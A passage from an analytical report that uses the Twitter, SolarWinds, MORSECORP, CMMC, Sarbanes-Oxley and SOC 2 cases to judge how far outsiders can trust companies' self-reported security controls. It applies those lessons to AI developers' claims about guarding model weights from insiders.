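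After the disclosure, the FTC began reviewing Zatko's allegations, according to two people who spoke to The Washington Post. Its best-documented finding concerned an instruction Elon Musk gave in December 2022, two months after he bought Twitter, when he told staff to give an outside writer full access to the company's systems. According to a February 2024 letter to Congress from Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, long-serving security employees feared that this would breach the order, so they kept the outsiders out of the systems and had colleagues look things up for them. Khan was defending her agency against House Republicans' accusations that it had harassed Musk, but on her account the order gave employees a legal reason to refuse an instruction from the owner, which the assessments had not done. This is about as direct a case of attempted management override as the public record contains,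 and it was stopped by a few employees who knew what the order required.

### The Security Statement

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In late 2020 customers discovered that state-backed hackers had broken into SolarWinds and inserted malicious code into Orion, which the company then distributed to its customers. For years the company's website had carried a "Security Statement" for customers, in which SolarWinds claimed that it set access to sensitive data "on a need-to-know / least privilege necessary basis", the same principle that OpenAI adopted as a goal in 2024.

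The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleged that this and other parts of the statement were false. It accused SolarWinds of failing for years to fix access problems, enforce strong passwords, monitor its networks properly and follow its own method for writing secure software. The SEC also sued Timothy Brown, the company's head of information security. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, the SEC had never sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident before.

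Much of the evidence came from inside SolarWinds. In 2018 an engineer warned that someone could exploit the company's remote-access arrangement and do almost anything without SolarWinds noticing until it was too late. Brown's presentations described critical assets as very vulnerable and access to critical systems as inappropriate. In late 2020 a security manager complained to a colleague that SolarWinds was far from a security-minded company.

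Similar messages probably turn up quite often in companies whose controls work, because security staff are there to find weaknesses and complain about them. The SEC could also choose the worst examples from years of correspondence, so these messages are less damning than they look next to the website. SolarWinds' lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025), objected that the agency had treated everyday discussions of risks "as if they were admissions of fraud". They had a client to defend, but the objection is fair for the engineer's warning and the manager's complaint. It is less persuasive for Brown's assessment of access, because he was the responsible executive and was describing the access controls that the website promised.

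### The ruling and the end of the case

On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the suit. Only the fraud claims based on the Security Statement survived, according to *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. Engelmayer therefore found that a court could hold SolarWinds liable for the statement if the SEC's facts were right, not that the statement was false.

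Judge Engelmayer rejected the SEC's claims about SolarWinds' formal filings with the agency, and dismissed its claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because the statements were too general for an investor to rely on. He also rejected a much broader argument. US law requires listed companies to keep adequate "internal accounting controls", and the SEC contended that this covered controls over access to software and networks. Engelmayer held that the phrase refers to financial accounting. Had the SEC won that point, it could have pursued a company for having weak access controls. After the ruling, it could pursue SolarWinds only for describing its controls inaccurately, a claim it couldn't bring against a company that publishes nothing about them.

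The two sides then exchanged evidence. In April 2025 SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial and claimed that the SEC now admitted that the company "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies", according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025). Corso (2025) reported in *SEC Calls For Trial In SolarWinds Data Breach Suit* that in June the SEC was still alleging "pervasively poor cybersecurity practices" and asking for a trial.

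Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company may set most permissions by need and still leave hundreds of accounts with more access than their owners should have. A claim of "least privilege" on a website has no stated error rate, so nobody can say how many exceptions would make it untrue. An auditor would have to choose that number before testing, and a jury would have had to choose it after the fact.

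The case never reached a jury. On July 2, three weeks before the judge was due to hear SolarWinds' motion, the parties told him that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach* (2025). Instead of settling, the SEC dropped the case on November 20. Under its *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the SEC cannot sue again over the same conduct, neither side pays the other's costs, and SolarWinds and Brown give up any claim against the agency. The SEC's public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and adds that it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties did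 not explain what had changed since July. The SEC had new leadership by then, which may have mattered more than the evidence did, so the dismissal is a poor reason to conclude that the statement was true.

### Liability as a reason to believe a claim

Readers often give a company's published claims some credit because lying would be illegal. This is reasonable if a false claim is likely to cost a company more than it gains, because companies with poor controls will then tend not to make the claim, and those that do make it are more likely to be telling the truth. How much credit this justifies depends on how likely someone is to discover the falsehood, how likely someone is then to sue, and how much the company would have to pay.

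Enforcement against false statements about insider controls is most likely to fail because nobody discovers that the statements are false. The FTC's first case against Twitter and the SEC's case against SolarWinds both followed break-ins that became public. An employee who quietly copies a model's weights, or plants a secret loyalty in a model, may never cause an event that leads anyone to recheck the company's security claims.

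A suit looks less likely since November 2025. Morrison Foerster expects the SEC to hesitate before bringing another fraud case over a security statement that isn't in an SEC filing or another document that investors commonly rely on. The firm notes that the SolarWinds statement was an awkward basis for a case, because the company had written it for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public, and Brown had not drafted it. Private investors can still sue, and SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a class action that also relied on the Security Statement. The FTC doesn't have to show intent or harm to investors, but it generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it, which is how Twitter could settle in 2011 without a fine and owe $150 million eleven years later. Companies that sell to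 the US government also risk liability under the False Claims Act.

This suggests giving an AI developer's precise claims more credit than its grand ones. OpenAI's 2024 statement that access to stored model weights needs more than one approver is the kind of factual claim that survived in the SolarWinds ruling. Its later promise of "explicit and continuous oversight" is closer to the general assurances that the judge threw out, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had less reason to check it. The statement about approvers would deserve still more credit in a prospectus for investors, where a company's lawyers are likely to ask for proof before approving it. Even there, the law gives a developer a reason to avoid false statements about its controls but not to disclose which ones it lacks.

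Liability can also reduce the evidence that reviewers need. Latham & Watkins argue that the SolarWinds suit made security professionals afraid of what they put in writing. If engineers therefore raise their worries only in conversation, leaders can more easily say they never knew, and a later auditor or whistleblower will have fewer documents to rely on.

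## US defence contractors: from self-scored security to outside certification

Twitter and SolarWinds described their access controls too loosely for anyone to measure how wrong the descriptions were. US defence contractors, by contrast, must give the government a numerical score, rating themselves against a fixed list of 110 security requirements under a method that the Defense Department (DoD) issued in 2020. Outsiders have later checked some of these contractors, and the difference between a firm's two scores shows how far off its self-score was. This comparison is not an experiment, because nobody chose the checked firms at random, and they may well be worse than the rest.

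### The list and the score

The list is NIST SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It protects "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data about weapons, which is not secret but the government wants to keep from adversaries. Contractors that hold such information on their own networks must implement the list under their contracts.

Access control accounts for 22 of the 110 requirements, according to CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The most basic is to let only authorised users into the system, and another is least privilege. The closest to a two-person rule is the requirement to separate duties, so that an employee who wants to do harm needs an accomplice.

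The scoring method, reproduced in the Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice*, starts every firm at 110 and subtracts points for each unmet requirement. A firm loses five points for a gap that could lead to serious exploitation of the network or large-scale theft of data, three for a gap with a confined effect, and one for any other gap. There are 42 five-point requirements, 14 three-point ones and 51 one-point ones. Two others, multi-factor authentication and approved encryption, carry a deduction of up to five points each, with a smaller deduction for partial use. The last requirement, a written security plan, carries no points because an assessor cannot score a firm without one. A firm that had only the plan would score −203, the lowest possible score.

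These weights matter for insider risk because a contractor loses five points for failing to keep out unauthorised users, but three for ignoring least privilege and one for failing to separate duties. It could therefore neglect the last two and still report 106. The method generally gives no credit for a partly introduced control, but a requirement still counts as implemented if the firm describes an "isolated enduring exception" in its security plan.

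The department says it has "Low" confidence in a self-score because the firm generated it. Confidence rises to "Medium" if trained government staff review the firm's security plan, and to "High" if they also examine evidence that the controls exist. A High assessment begins with the contractor submitting its own score, so the department ends up with two scores for the same contractor. The average difference between the two scores would measure overstatement much better than any single scandal, as long as the department had not mainly chosen firms it already suspected.

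### What auditors found in 2019

Before contractors reported point scores, the DoD Office of Inspector General tested whether they had the required controls. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors chose 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, without using statistical sampling. They dropped 17, mostly because a contract had expired or the firm kept no relevant information on its own network, and added one firm that an earlier audit had criticised. One of these ten used government equipment, so the auditors could test controls at only nine.

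All nine contractors had weaknesses. Seven did not enforce multi-factor authentication, and six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. Three did not match employees' access to their duties and did not properly produce or review reports of activity on their systems, so they would have struggled to notice an employee misusing access he should not have had. One of the three gave every user the same access because some of its staff did several jobs. Another had set up activity reports on only 18 of its more than 200 devices and systems.

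The nine firms were chosen by judgement, so their results cannot establish a failure rate for all 12,075. Some of the findings were also disputes about how strict the requirements should be. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and screens that lock after 15 minutes. The NIST list specifies neither, and the department's own chief information office objected. The failures on access and activity reports are more serious because they concern things the list plainly requires.

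The most useful finding for judging self-attestation is that a firm the auditors call Contractor B had certified its own compliance but was one of the three firms with poor access control. It had also left open a security flaw for which a fix had existed since 2011. A Navy lawyer had considered the firm's certification sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency likewise believed that two contractors complied fully because each had written a security plan, but the auditors found weaknesses at both.

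The department had accepted contractors' promises for years without settling whether it had the right to check them. Officials at the Missile Defense Agency and the Navy told the auditors that their contracts did not let them inspect a contractor's network, and the auditors suggested adding a right-to-audit clause.

The audits prompted some repairs. One contractor turned on multi-factor authentication during its audit. The firm from the earlier audit was slower, and eight months after that audit its staff could still copy protected information onto any removable device. Inside Defense reported that another audit by the inspector general found similar failures among contractors doing military research.

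### MORSECORP's two scores

The settlement with MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, provides the matched pair of figures that the 2019 audit could not. The company admitted the figures, which come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104, six points short of perfect. In July 2022 an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142, a difference of 246 points on a scale that spans 313. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* (2025), the consultant found that MORSECORP had not implemented 78% of the required measures.

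Part of the gap could be innocent. The scores are 18 months apart, and a firm could overstate its score without meaning to deceive anyone if it wrongly gave itself credit for half-finished controls. But MORSECORP would have had to make that mistake on a great many controls. It also admitted that it lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it reported a score of 104. A self-assessment is supposed to be a review of those plans.

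MORSECORP's delay in correcting its score is harder to excuse. It left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after prosecutors served it with a subpoena. The failures it admitted end in February 2023, so it may have been repairing its controls and waiting for a better score to report. Even so, for those eleven months the Army and the Air Force were relying on a score that the company had reason to believe was wrong by more than half the scale's range.

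This case involves one company and came to light because somebody sued, so it shows how wrong a self-score can be but not how wrong they usually are. It also shows that a precise number can be as unreliable as a vague assurance. The precision helped only after someone else applied the same method.

### Paying people to report false claims

That lawsuit was brought under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. If a contract requires certain security controls and the contractor knows it lacks them, its invoices can count as false claims. The act allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The person need not be an employee, but employees are most likely to know both what a company reported and what it did.

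To protect the investigation, the whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the Justice Department can read it but the company cannot. The whistleblower in this case, named Berich in the court papers, sued in January 2023, according to his lawyers at the Whistleblower Law Collaborative. The subpoena followed in March and the corrected score in June. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000, or about 18.5%. The act generally sets the share at 15% to 25% when the government takes over the case.

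A financial reward can bring a false statement to light before it causes visible harm. This addresses the main weakness in the enforcement against Twitter and SolarWinds, where regulators acted only after break-ins had become public. Foley & Lardner point out that the MORSECORP settlement doesn't indicate any breach or compromise of protected information. In a larger case in November 2026, two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million. The government alleged that they had lacked required controls and security plans and had submitted inaccurate assessments, but it did not identify a cyberattack or data breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

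Such cases are still rare. MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and only the third to focus on NIST SP 800-171, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). A contractor that inflates its score therefore runs a small risk of having to pay a large sum. The law also covers only claims for government money. An AI developer could face such a suit for falsely describing its insider controls in a contract with the US military, but the same description on its public website would not be enough on its own.

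The MORSECORP case may also have given contractors a reason to avoid outside assessments. It was the first such settlement based on a firm's failure to update its self-score after an outside assessment produced a lower one, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025). Unless the government makes outside assessments compulsory, a cautious executive might decide that it is safer not to commission one, because the company could be sued for ignoring the findings.

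### Certification, and its suspension

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to do that. It adds few new security requirements for most firms, and mainly changes who has to confirm that a firm meets the existing ones. It has three levels, depending on what information a contractor handles:

| Level | What the firm handles | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The firm itself, every year, against 15 requirements |
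| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | An outside assessor in most cases, otherwise the firm itself, every three years, against the 110 requirements |
| 3 | Information needing stronger protection | Government assessors, every three years, against more than 130 requirements |

The department expected about 37% of defence contractors to need Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Outside assessors would examine 35% of all contractors, and the other 2% could assess themselves. A firm with gaps may submit a plan to fix them but has to close them within 180 days, according to SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Compliance Roadmap*.

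Under CMMC, an outside assessor scores the contractor from scratch against a list of security requirements that the government wrote. Unlike Twitter, which chose the framework for PwC's attestation, a contractor can't pass by choosing a lenient standard and meeting it. The contractor still hires and pays its assessor, so that conflict of interest remains.

CMMC also requires a senior company official to affirm compliance every year in the government's database. This is still self-attestation, but it makes it harder for executives to say later that the score was a technician's mistake. Because the affirmation is a formal statement to the government, a false one could also support a False Claims Act case.

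Phase 1, which began on November 10, 2025, required self-assessments and affirmations. Phase 2 would have made outside certification a condition of many contracts from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended it on July 13 that year and kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). A memo of September 3 then told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a reform task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps by late October. The pause was still in force when contractors testified to Congress on November 18.

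For now, the department again relies on self-scores, with some assessments by its own staff. Contractors may also have more incentive to inflate their scores than before. Tevora's *CMMC Compliance Deadlines in 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, says that contractors could once remain eligible by reporting any score, however poor, but must now report full implementation to qualify. This overstates the requirement, since firms can have 180 days to close gaps, but a low score still has worse consequences than it used to. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) concludes that enforcement now depends more heavily on the accuracy of self-assessments.

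### Cost and the supply of assessors

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, justified the suspension by citing "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The federal Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

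Those two figures weaken the case against outside assessment specifically. If they describe similar firms, the outside check costs about $205,000, roughly a third of the total. The firm would have to spend the rest anyway, presumably much of it on controls that its contracts already required. Self-assessment may also look cheaper partly because some firms don't do the work, as MORSECORP's self-reported score of 104 suggests.

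Certification still burdens very small firms. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the November hearing that it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessor and any necessary repairs. Without asking for a lower standard, he wanted the department to mark sensitive information more clearly so that fewer firms would need certification, and he said the task force agreed. The inspector general's auditors had already found in 2019 that the department did not know which contractors held such information. Seven years later, that failure is costing contractors money, because a supplier that can't tell which drawings are sensitive may have to protect them all.

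The shortage of assessors may be harder to fix than the cost. LowerPlane's *CMMC 2.0* (2026) counted fewer than 600 active assessors in March, against a projected need of 2,000 to 3,000, and about 1,042 certified contractors out of 76,598. LowerPlane is a vendor that benefits if the backlog sounds alarming, so these numbers are rough. But even with twice as many assessors, many contractors could not have been certified by November, through no fault of their own. The department could have dealt with this by extending the deadline for firms already in the queue.

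The people affected are divided, mostly according to their interests. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors had an obvious reason to support it. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in keeping certification, replied that nothing can substitute for outside verification and that the industry had already tried self-attestation and failed. The 2019 audit supports its claim about self-attestation's record. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, 78.2% of respondents were already certified or still working towards certification despite the pause, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Some may have little choice, since only 23.3%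 of the prime contractors surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors.

The objections about cost and capacity apply much less to advanced AI developers. Regulators would need assessors for only a handful of companies, and a bill of $600,000 is trivial for a business that spends billions on computing. Davies also criticises CMMC for focusing too much on assessments at a single point in time, and that criticism applies more to AI developers. A defence manufacturer's network may not change much in the three years between assessments, but an AI developer's systems will, and only an executive's yearly affirmation would cover the time in between.

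## Company accounts and SOC 2 reports: management's statement and the auditor's test

The Defense Department suspended compulsory outside certification before it took full effect, so nobody yet knows how much it would have improved on contractors' self-scores. US listed companies have had a similar arrangement since 2004. Their executives state every year whether the company's controls over its accounts work, and at larger companies an outside auditor tests those controls and publishes a separate opinion. Researchers can compare these companies with smaller ones, which don't have the auditor's test. The SOC 2 reports that AI developers cite similarly combine a statement by management with an auditor's test.

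### Two opinions on the same controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, the procedures for preventing errors and fraud in the accounts. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to give its own opinion on those controls, in addition to its opinion on the accounts. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work.

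The current standard for testing controls is the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are control failures serious enough that a major misstatement in the accounts could go undetected. One material weakness makes the company's controls ineffective, and the PCAOB noted in an earlier version of the standard that such a weakness may exist even when the accounts are correct. For example, a company that lets any clerk pay any supplier has a weakness even if no clerk has stolen anything. An auditor could apply the same rule to an AI developer and find a weakness if every engineer were able to copy the model's weights, even if none had done so.

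The auditor's opinion describes the controls on one date, normally the last day of the financial year. A company whose control failed all spring can therefore still receive a clean opinion if it repairs the control in the autumn. Section 404 also covers only controls over financial reporting, such as limits on who can change the ledger. If an AI developer listed its shares, its auditor would have no duty under Section 404 to test who could copy a model.

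### Testing one access control

Suppose a company lets employees post entries to its main ledger only after the finance director has approved their access. The auditor begins with a walkthrough, following one request from start to finish. She reads the form, asks the finance director what he checks, and watches an administrator switch on the permission. This tests the control's design, and she may also learn that staff have a quicker way of arranging access.

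The auditor then needs a list of everyone who received access during the year. She should take it from the ledger software, which includes people who got access without an approved request. The file of approved requests would leave those people out, so every name she checked would have an approval.

Suppose there are 800 names. The auditor draws 25 at random and looks for an approval dated before each person's access began. For some of them she also repeats the finance director's check, comparing the employee's job with the access requested. Auditors call this re-performance. If he approved someone who didn't need the ledger, that counts as an exception even though the paperwork is complete. For each exception, she finds out why it happened, whether the employee used the access, and whether another control would have caught any misuse. She then judges whether the problem is a material weakness.

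A sample of 25 is good at finding common failures but poor at finding rare ones. If 40 of the 800 people lacked a valid approval, the sample would miss all 40 about 27% of the time. If only one person lacked approval, it would miss that person about 97% of the time. Accountants can accept this because a single improper permission seldom changes a large company's accounts much, but a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. An auditor of an AI developer could use software to compare every recorded copy with the approvals, which would remove the sampling problem. The auditor would still have to look for ways to copy the weights without leaving a record.

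These tests are weakest against management override. If the chief executive tells the finance director to approve a request, the approval is genuine and correctly dated, so the auditor will probably pass it. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) describes a study of about 14,000 auditor opinions and 127 frauds. Chief executives featured in 111 of the frauds. Auditors had reported a control weakness before about 30% of the 127, but investors had no such warning of the rest. An auditor could test for override by asking the finance director in private when he last refused a senior colleague, and then looking for a record of the refusal.

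### How often a clean report is wrong

The first round of auditor testing, in 2004 and 2005, showed that some executives knew little about their own controls. Accounting Today's *Internal control flaws getting out of control* reported that, among companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate, 94% had certified them as effective in the previous quarterly filing. Only 43% had warned investors of any deficiency. One person quoted in the article thought managers might not have known about the problems "because they weren't testing". The 94% covers only companies that failed the auditor's test, so it is not the error rate for all self-attestations. But it suggests that many false statements about controls come from people who haven't checked, and that a penalty for lying does little to deter them.

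An auditor's signature is less reassuring than it sounds. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, studied companies that later corrected their published accounts and were known to have had control weaknesses at the time of the errors. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in the reports issued with the original accounts, and that share fell over time. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, usually with their auditor's agreement.

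If that rate applied to all companies, one with a material weakness would still get a clean report about 68% of the time. A company without one would nearly always get a clean report, so a clean report would be only about one and a half times as likely if the company had no material weakness, which makes it weak evidence that there is none. A report that admits a weakness is much stronger evidence, because companies have little reason to invent one.

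This figure probably understates how reliable clean reports are. A company that discloses a weakness and repairs it may never have to correct its accounts, and would then not appear in Rice and Weber's sample. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a correction.

Disclosing a weakness can also expose a company to penalties. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later examined 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News (2015). The American Accounting Association's summary says the companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to face penalties, even among cases with evidence of deliberate misstatement. The researchers' explanation is that executives who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they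 were unaware of it. MORSECORP's settlement gave defence contractors a similar reason not to commission an outside assessment. A regulator who wants AI developers to report their own control failures would have to ensure that developers who stay silent end up worse off than those who disclose.

### Leaving the auditor out

In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's test, according to the GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). Their managers still have to assess the controls. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, based on a comparison of fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies (Free Writings, 2018). It also estimates that operating performance was $719 million lower over the period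 because companies failed to fix weaknesses they had not reported, and that failure to disclose ineffective controls delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

The lost performance alone was nearly twice the saving. The $935 million is a different kind of cost, because the shares would have fallen anyway. The delay shifted losses from people who sold in the meantime to those who bought from them. Because no auditor had tested the exempt companies' controls, the researchers also had to estimate how much misreporting there was, so the exact sums are less reliable than the comparison.

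Self-assessment seems to have some value. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* covers companies with market values below $150 million. Material misstatements became less likely once the smallest companies had to assess their own controls, and the improvement was larger than at somewhat bigger companies that already had an auditor's test. The bigger companies had started earlier and may have had less left to fix. Still, managers who have to examine their controls probably find and fix some problems, though an outsider can't tell from their statements which managers examined their controls carefully.

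US policy is moving towards relying more on management. The SEC had already exempted smaller companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the auditor's test, according to Cooley's *SEC Amends ‘Accelerated Filer’ Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020). The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed a much wider exemption. Only the largest category of company would need the test, and the threshold for that category would rise from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion, Soyoung Ho reported. That would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

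The SEC hopes that lighter rules will persuade more companies to list. The number of US companies reporting to it fell from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, told the agency that about 81% of the companies it had analysed would by default have no auditor's test. Umesh (2026), citing the Financial Times in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that audit firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees. By late November the SEC had not adopted the change, and A&O Shearman, in *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), expected final rules in early 2027.

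### Frauds that auditors miss

Auditors have a modest record of catching outright fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended heavily on employees, journalists and industry regulators, and less than one might expect on investors, the SEC and auditors. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could expect a financial reward. Almost all of these cases predate the auditor's test of controls, so auditors may have done better since, though employees would still have the advantage of being at the company all year.

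Studies of reported frauds miss the ones that nobody found, but the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, makes it possible to estimate how many there were. About a fifth of large listed companies used Andersen in 2001. After the scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems, and journalists and investors were suspicious of the companies too. On several measures, Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies before the scandal. If more of their old frauds then came to light, the most likely explanation is the extra scrutiny.

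Comparing the two rates of discovery suggests that about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. This is an upper estimate, because some frauds would have gone undetected despite the extra scrutiny. An AI developer's clean record on insider incidents calls for similar caution, especially if nobody outside the company has looked for any.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

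An auditor owes duties to the public, but "management retains and pays the auditor", as a speaker for the PCAOB put it in a review of the board's first three years. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. Sarbanes-Oxley reduced this conflict by making a committee of directors responsible for hiring the auditor and by banning auditors from selling many other services to the same company.

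Rice and Weber's results suggest that some of the conflict remained. Companies that paid their auditors more for services other than the audit were less likely to disclose an existing weakness. Larger companies, companies that needed to raise money, and clients of the largest audit firms were also less likely to disclose one. Companies were more likely to do so if their auditor had put in more effort or if they had recently changed their auditor or management. These are correlations, and companies that buy more non-audit services may differ from others in ways that also make weaknesses harder to find. But the result for new auditors agrees with what happened to Andersen's former clients.

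The PCAOB checks auditors by reviewing a selection of their work. Each year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the rest every three years, according to Thomson Reuters. When inspectors conclude that an auditor did not gather enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or the controls, they list the audit in Part I.A of their report. The opinion may still have been right. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole profession.

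Across the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, 12% of inspected audits had such deficiencies in 2020, and 26% did in both 2022 and 2023. The share fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to the latest results, published in August (Flook, 2026). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB put the 2024 rate across all inspected firms at 39%.

Either the big firms' work improved very quickly or the inspectors became less likely to find fault. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues for suspicion. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been about 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement but none for this one. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the board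 and the inspection programme had mostly changed in the meantime, and Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB had lost about 9% of its budget and 5% of its staff.

But inspectors still faulted a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton, and 66% of those in a separate programme for brokerage firms, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB could settle much of the doubt by having a second team review some of the same big-firm audits without seeing the first team's conclusions. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the profession's own Center for Audit Quality welcomes the lower rates as a sign of progress but cautions that inspection findings don't measure a firm's overall quality.

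### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 reports are voluntary. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed them for companies that handle other businesses' data. Such a company can show one report to all its customers instead of letting each send an inspector.

Management describes the system and signs an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls meet the institute's criteria. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on both. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and the results.

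A Type II report is therefore much better evidence, but only about the system in management's description, and the company decides what that system includes. The company must include security among the criteria, but may leave out confidentiality, privacy, availability and the accuracy of processing. The accountant also judges the controls against the company's own commitments and requirements. If a developer has never committed to stopping executives from copying a model, the accountant may have no reason to test whether they could.

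Customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report to find out whether their data is safe, so a developer has more reason to describe the service they use than the clusters where it trains new models. A report on that service may cover some copies of a released model's weights, because the servers that answer customers must hold them. It may not cover the training cluster, where an insider could also steal an unreleased model or plant a secret loyalty. The report may also exclude controls run by a cloud provider, even if the provider's machines hold the weights. OpenAI's governance framework does not specify the scope of its SOC 2 audits.

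The SOC 2 criteria address senior people, since they include board oversight and the company's ethical standards. An accountant might test these by reading board minutes and checking that executives had signed a code of conduct. Those checks would not show that an engineer could refuse an order from the chief executive and keep his job.

Fewer people also check the accountant's work on a SOC 2 report. The PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies and brokerages, but not SOC 2 work. Accounting firms review one another's SOC 2 engagements, much as they reviewed one another's audits of listed companies before Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies normally share the full report only with customers and others who agree to keep it confidential, so the public rarely sees the exceptions the auditor found.

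### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security audits, of producing fake audits. The group described its members as dissatisfied customers who had pooled their resources to investigate. The American Bazaar quotes its claim that Delve gave customers "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". DeepDelver also alleged in *Delve* that the company hosted web pages listing security measures that its customers had never put in place.

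Most of the evidence came from a spreadsheet, apparently open to anyone with the link, that led to hundreds of confidential draft reports. According to *The Delve Scandal*, on the blog of the vendor Captain Compliance, the drafts already contained the auditors' conclusions and test results. Customers had paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a SOC 2 Type II report. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

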